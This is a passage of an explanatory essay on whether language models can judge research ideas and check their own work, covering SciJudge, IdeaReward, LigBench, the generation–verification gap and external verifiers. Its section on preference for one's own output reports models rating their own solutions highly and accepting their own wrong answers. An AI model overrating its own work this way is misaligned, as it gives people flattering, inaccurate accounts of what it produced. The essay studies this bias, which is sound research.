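Research ideas have no test suite to supply correct labels, so *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations. The team built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair are matched by field and publication time, and one has clearly more citations. Their judge, SciJudge, reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons about them and predicts which has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise.

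Training raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper whichever one came first. On papers published after the training period, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. The model also improved when the researchers matched papers by author and institution or by topic, so it had not simply learned to recognise famous authors or popular subjects.

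Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of SciJudge to train a model that proposes ideas. The model writes several ideas in response to a paper, SciJudge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The average reward in a group is therefore always 50%, just as the average Elo rating is fixed. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. But they also preferred the trained model's ideas 73.0% of the time when the rewards came from an untrained judge, and nobody carried out the ideas.

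The paper justifies this tournament by saying that ideas are easier to compare than to score alone, but it did not train a pointwise version to test this. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) later trained a scalar model with the pairwise loss on 19,670 pairs of research ideas. The pairs came from peer reviews, citations and artificially constructed examples. They compared the model, which scores each idea alone, with 23 other judges. The table shows how often four judges ordered pairs correctly, with half credit for ties.

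| Judge | Review-based pairs | Citation-based pairs |
|---|---|---|
| IdeaReward (Qwen3-8B), scores one idea | 67.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no special training | 62.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no special training | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| SciJudge, compares two | 51.6% | 60.6% |

The small model that scored each idea on its own beat every other judge, including those that compared ideas, but it had an advantage because its training examples came from the same kinds of source as the test. When experts compared the ideas that IdeaReward and GPT-5.5 had picked from the same sets of seven, they preferred IdeaReward's in 63.3% of the cases with a winner, but the preference was not statistically significant.

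SciJudge's 51.6% is surprising because the 30-billion-parameter version reached 88.5% on review-based pairs in Tong and colleagues' own test. That test used abstracts, which often report results, whereas Xin and colleagues reduced each paper to a research question, motivation, method and experiment plan. SciJudge may therefore have learned to assess finished papers but not untested ideas. As with the forecaster trained on leaderboard results, its accuracy depended on how closely the test resembled the training data.

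IdeaReward's training has an advantage over the usual pairs of answers to the same question because it compares papers that ask different research questions, which links the scores of ideas on different subjects. Adding 3 points to every idea about one question would change the score gaps in these pairs and usually increase the loss. But if each training pair stays within one research area, as the review-based test pairs do, adding points to every idea in one area would not change the loss. The scores also have no fixed zero point, so any pass mark would have to come from ideas with known results.

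## Whether a model that compares better than it scores can check its own work

Anyone who doubts that language models can check their own work can build an argument from the evidence on comparison. It has four premises:

1. Models order answers better when they see them side by side than when they score them one at a time.
2. They therefore carry no standard of quality from one prompt to the next.
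3. A model needs such a standard to verify its work.
4. A model needs to verify its work in order to improve without outside feedback.

If all four claims were true, a model left to itself could not improve. The first is mostly true of models that developers simply prompt for a score, with exceptions such as polished wrong answers. The rest of the argument is weaker, partly because it uses "verify" in two senses. Accepting or rejecting a single answer requires a standard, but a model can also get better results by choosing among several answers, which requires only ranking them.

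### From better comparison to no standard

A model with a sound standard could still compare answers better than it scores them. Noise that affects all the answers to a prompt equally cancels when the model compares them, whole-number scores can hide differences the model has detected, and the usual training on preferences rewards only the gap between two scores. So we can't conclude that a model lacks a sound standard just because it compares better than it scores. Checking its verdicts on single answers is a more direct way to test whether it has one.

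Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of NBA games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time. They also showed the model one proposed score at a time and asked whether that score was correct. It accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

Suppose two people disagree about a game and one of them is right. If the model's errors are independent, it accepts the right claim and rejects the wrong one 70% of the time, and does the reverse 2.4% of the time. It accepts both 10% of the time and neither 18%. A judge with no standard could not favor the right claim this way, because each prompt contained a single claim. However, the wrong scores were altered versions of the right ones, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to reject.

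In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the same pass mark to every question. Models rated their own solutions to mathematics problems out of 10, and the researchers kept those rated 8 or more. For four Qwen-2 models, accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points higher among the kept solutions than in the full set. A common pass mark helps only where it falls between the scores of right and wrong answers, so the scores must have been somewhat comparable across questions. The gain was small, but the models date from 2024 and rated each solution only once.

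The best pass mark was similar for most models, but Song and colleagues do not expect it to carry over to other kinds of task. This fits the earlier evidence that a stated confidence of 80% meant different things on chart-reading and on research conjectures. The shift between tasks is a weakness, but it does not mean that the models lack a standard.

### Borrowing a standard

Even a judge that could only compare could give a verdict on a single item if somebody supplied an anchor. Suppose an expert picks a research proposal that is only just good enough to fund. The judge compares a new proposal with it 20 times and prefers the new one 8 times. If we set the anchor's strength to zero, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the new proposal a strength of

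ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41,

which puts it below the line.

Twenty comparisons are too few to be sure that a proposal is worse than the anchor. An equally good proposal would win 8 or fewer of them about 25% of the time. Winning 80 of 200 comparisons is the same 40% win rate, but an equally good proposal would win 80 or fewer only 0.3% of the time. More comparisons won't help if the judge prefers the anchor because it is longer, but using several borderline anchors of different lengths and styles would reduce this risk.

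The verdict also depends on the expert having judged the anchor correctly, and no number of comparisons with the anchor can reveal that the anchor itself was unfit to fund. With an anchor, the model doesn't need to carry a standard between prompts, but the standard still has to come from outside the comparisons. In the analysis of "both bad" votes, the experts who cast those votes supplied it.

The choice of anchor can greatly change the results. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 22 models to 750 prompts and had five judges compare every pair of models. They then tested how much of the full ranking they could recover by comparing each model with just one anchor.

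With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation with the full ranking (Kendall's tau) was 0.957 when the anchor was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest model. The correlation was lower with o3 because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't show which of the other models is better. Weak models also made poor anchors. Changing the anchor altered the agreement with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while changing the judge altered it by 0.18.

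Don-Yehiya and colleagues used anchors to rank models, not to set a pass mark. An anchor for a pass mark must be just good enough to pass, even if most candidates are far better or worse. A candidate that wins all 20 comparisons with the anchor clearly passes, but the formula then gives it infinite strength, so the result can't show how good it is or rank it against another candidate that also won all 20.

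### Rating ideas against reviewed papers

*LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rates research ideas using 11,164 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS as anchors. It converts the reviewers' scores for these papers to a scale from 0 to 5. A language model reduces each idea and each paper to its goal, main advance, methods and planned experiments, so that differences in presentation matter less. The model gives a new idea a starting score and then compares the idea with similar papers.

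After each comparison, the software updates the idea's score with the Elo rule that Co-Scientist uses, but with 1.5 in place of 400 to suit the shorter scale. If an idea scored 2.5 is compared with a paper scored 3.0, the idea's expected result is 0.32. K, which sets how far one result can move the score, starts at 0.5, so a win raises the idea's score to 2.84 and a loss lowers it to 2.34.

In the Co-Scientist tournament, both hypotheses' ratings change after a match, so the average rating does not measure their quality. In LigBench, the papers' scores stay fixed and only the new idea's score changes, which keeps the scale constant. LigBench's accuracy then depends on the judge. On 269 pairs of similar papers, GPT-5 picked the one with the higher overall review score 82.0% of the time, compared with 54.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's mistakes were mostly on close pairs, with an average gap of 0.11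 points. The reviews were public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. When AI researchers with PhD-level expertise judged 100 other pairs, they agreed with the model on overall quality 71% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also ran the full procedure on 50 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2025 and on ideas that language models had written.

| Group | Average overall rating |
|---|---|
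| Reference papers, as scored by reviewers | 2.83 |
| NeurIPS 2025 papers, accepted | 2.55 |
| NeurIPS 2025 papers, rejected | 2.04 |
| Ideas from GPT-5.2 | 3.97 |
| Ideas from GPT-4o | 0.67 |

The accepted papers scored higher than the rejected ones, so the order is right. The scores themselves look wrong, because the accepted papers fell below the average of a reference set in which more than a third of the papers were rejected. GPT-5.2's untested ideas scored 1.4 points above the accepted papers. The ideas may be very good, but the judge may also favour text written by a language model. With a pass mark of 2.83, the average accepted paper would fail and the average GPT-5.2 idea would pass.

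LigBench stops when an idea's score barely changes, but this doesn't show that the score is accurate. K shrinks by 5% after each comparison, so the score would settle even if the judge were consistently wrong.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Many hopes for self-improvement rest on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song and colleagues define the generation–verification gap to measure this. If J(f) is the average accuracy of a model f, and f* is the distribution of answers after a judge has filtered or reweighted them, then

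gap = J(f*) − J(f).

When the judge only accepts or rejects answers, the gap is much the same as the verifier gain discussed earlier. But the definition also allows the judge to filter answers through a knockout tournament, one of the methods tested, so a judge with no absolute standard could still produce a positive gap.

They sampled 128 answers to each question and had the same model check them. On mathematics, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every checking method, while medium and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned before scoring. The table shows three Qwen-2 models' results on two other tasks, factual questions and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles.

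| Model size (parameters) | Facts, accuracy | Facts, gap in points | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

Checking a Sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet it nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy and didn't help the two smaller ones at all. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check. On factual questions, no model gained as much as one point, probably because recognising the right answer took the same knowledge as recalling it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found a similar pattern with 37 models, which gained more from checking in mathematics and logic puzzles than in tasks that depend on factual or specialist knowledge.

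The basketball result seems to contradict this, since GPT 5.4 judged scores that it could not reliably recall. Davidson and colleagues offer an explanation. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and the gap between the two abilities closed with further training. So a model can show a large gap on facts it has met only a few times, but little or none on very obscure or very familiar ones. The two studies also used different wrong answers, since the models in *Mind the Gap* checked their own mistakes, which they presumably found plausible.

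When the researchers later replaced the answer to a fact in the training data, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. Such a model would accept two contradictory answers if it checked them separately. Showing it both answers together would expose the contradiction, but the researchers didn't test whether it would then choose the newer one.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap is not universal. Some improvements also don't need a judge. For example, a majority vote among a model's own answers raises accuracy whenever the right answer is the most common one.

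### What selection and training can add

Selection alone can never beat pass@N, because the chosen answer is always one of the N. Training on the selected answers can change the model, and therefore pass@N itself. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, so pass@4 is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. If training raises the share of right attempts to 30%, pass@4 rises to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%.

Training on problems a model can solve might also teach it methods that help with problems it had always failed. Song and colleagues considered this possibility but didn't observe it. In their experiments, the only gains beyond the gap came from models learning to put their answers in the required format.

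Repeating the cycle brings smaller and smaller gains if the judge keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts are right, and the judge accepts all of these and 27 of the 90 wrong ones. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, its accuracy rises to 10/37, or 27%. If the judge accepts a random 30% of the wrong answers each round, accuracy reaches 55% after the second round and 80% after the third. But if the judge accepts the same 27 wrong answers every time, accuracy stays at 27%, because there are no other wrong answers left to reject.

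The results with Qwen-1.5 models looked more like the second case. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more reliable on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given many attempts (pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k). Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise some rare right answers, which training on the selected answers then removed.

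### The case for external verifiers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that models should propose solutions and separate, reliable programs should check them. They point out that the idea that checking is easier than solving comes from the theory of computation. It may not apply to a language model that works by approximately retrieving what it has seen, because the difficulty of the underlying problem would then hardly matter.

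GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring requires colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld is a puzzle about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised. GPT-4 either checked its own solution or had a program check it, and it could try again for up to 15 rounds. The last two columns come from a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts.

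| Problem | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-checking | Solved with a program checking | Right solutions GPT-4 accepts | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |

On graph colouring, GPT-4's verdicts were useless, as the strong claim predicts. It rejected almost every solution and accepted right ones slightly less often than wrong ones. The result on the disguised puzzle was nearly the same. But on the Game of 24 and ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 could usually tell right solutions from wrong ones, and it solved 15 more Blocksworld problems when it checked its own work. GPT-4 therefore had a usable standard for only some of the tasks.

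In these tests, GPT-4's only feedback from the program was whether its solution was right. When the program also pointed out the first error, the share of Blocksworld problems solved rose from 60% to 87%, but this made little difference on the other three kinds of problem. When GPT-4 made 15 fresh attempts without feedback and the program picked a correct one, it solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems, 40% of the colouring problems, 68% of Blocksworld and 9% of the disguised version. These figures are pass@15, the highest score possible for any judge that chooses among 15 attempts. The program was valuable mainly because it never rejected a right solution or accepted a wrong one.

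One reply is that the self-checking loop was a harsh test. Whenever GPT-4 wrongly rejected a correct solution, it wrote another, often after reading its own mistaken criticism. A system that kept all the attempts and ranked them at the end would have been less likely to lose the correct one, but Stechly and colleagues did not try this. Another is that GPT-4 dates from 2023. DeepSeekMath-V2 has since used verdicts on its own proofs to solve olympiad problems, and several general-purpose models judge single proofs well without a reference.

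These replies weaken the claim that models can't check themselves, but the practical advice still holds. When a reliable program can check an answer, a model's judgment can at best match the program's. For essays and research ideas, which no such program can check, Stechly and colleagues suggest combining several partial critics.

### Preference for one's own output

A model that overrates all its own answers equally can still choose the best of them, but this bias affects the result when the model applies a pass mark or compares its work with somebody else's. Suppose a model's proposal is exactly as good as a human-written anchor at the pass mark, so that it should win half the comparisons. If the model's preference for its own writing adds 0.41 to the proposal's strength, the proposal wins 60% of them and appears to be clearly above the pass mark.

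When the models in *Mind the Gap* rated their own solutions, every model's most common rating was 10. Buvanesh and colleagues cite two other studies that document models' preference for their own output, including *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). But Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred a stronger model's answers to their own, even though they could not produce answers as good.

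Training can strengthen a model's preference for its own answers while improving its judgement of other models' work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared Qwen models before and after they were trained to reason. The trained models solved more problems and became better at judging solutions from other model families, but they also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. That may be partly because a model that corrects its easy mistakes while solving has only the hard ones left to judge. Even so, the result means that a model can be useful for checking other models' work and gain little from checking its own.

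### When software supplies the verdict

Mechanical checks avoid both the model's lack of a standard and its preference for its own work. A proof checker accepts or rejects each proof on its own, regardless of which model wrote it. This matters most for problems nobody has solved before, because they have no reference solution. Buvanesh and colleagues mention the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to which OpenAI published a solution in September 2026.

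Some tasks fall between these cases. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) has a language model write small Python programs that check answers, then searches for the set of programs whose verdicts best match a collection of answers already labelled right or wrong. On mathematics, coding and other tasks, the selected programs predicted the labels better than the model's first set did, by up to 55 points on F1, a standard accuracy measure. Giving a model the selected programs as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17 points. The labels supply the standard for these checks, much as an expert does by choosing an anchor.

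Even a mechanical check covers only what someone has set it up to check. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that when a language model writes the formal statements, a proof checker can confirm each step but not that the model has covered every case. Simpler checks have the same limit, since they can confirm that a proposed solution works but not that there are no others.

The HMMT problem shows how this can happen. The values behind the wrong answer, 576, satisfy all three equations, so a program that substituted them into the equations would find no error. The mistake was to overlook a second set of values with a smaller product.
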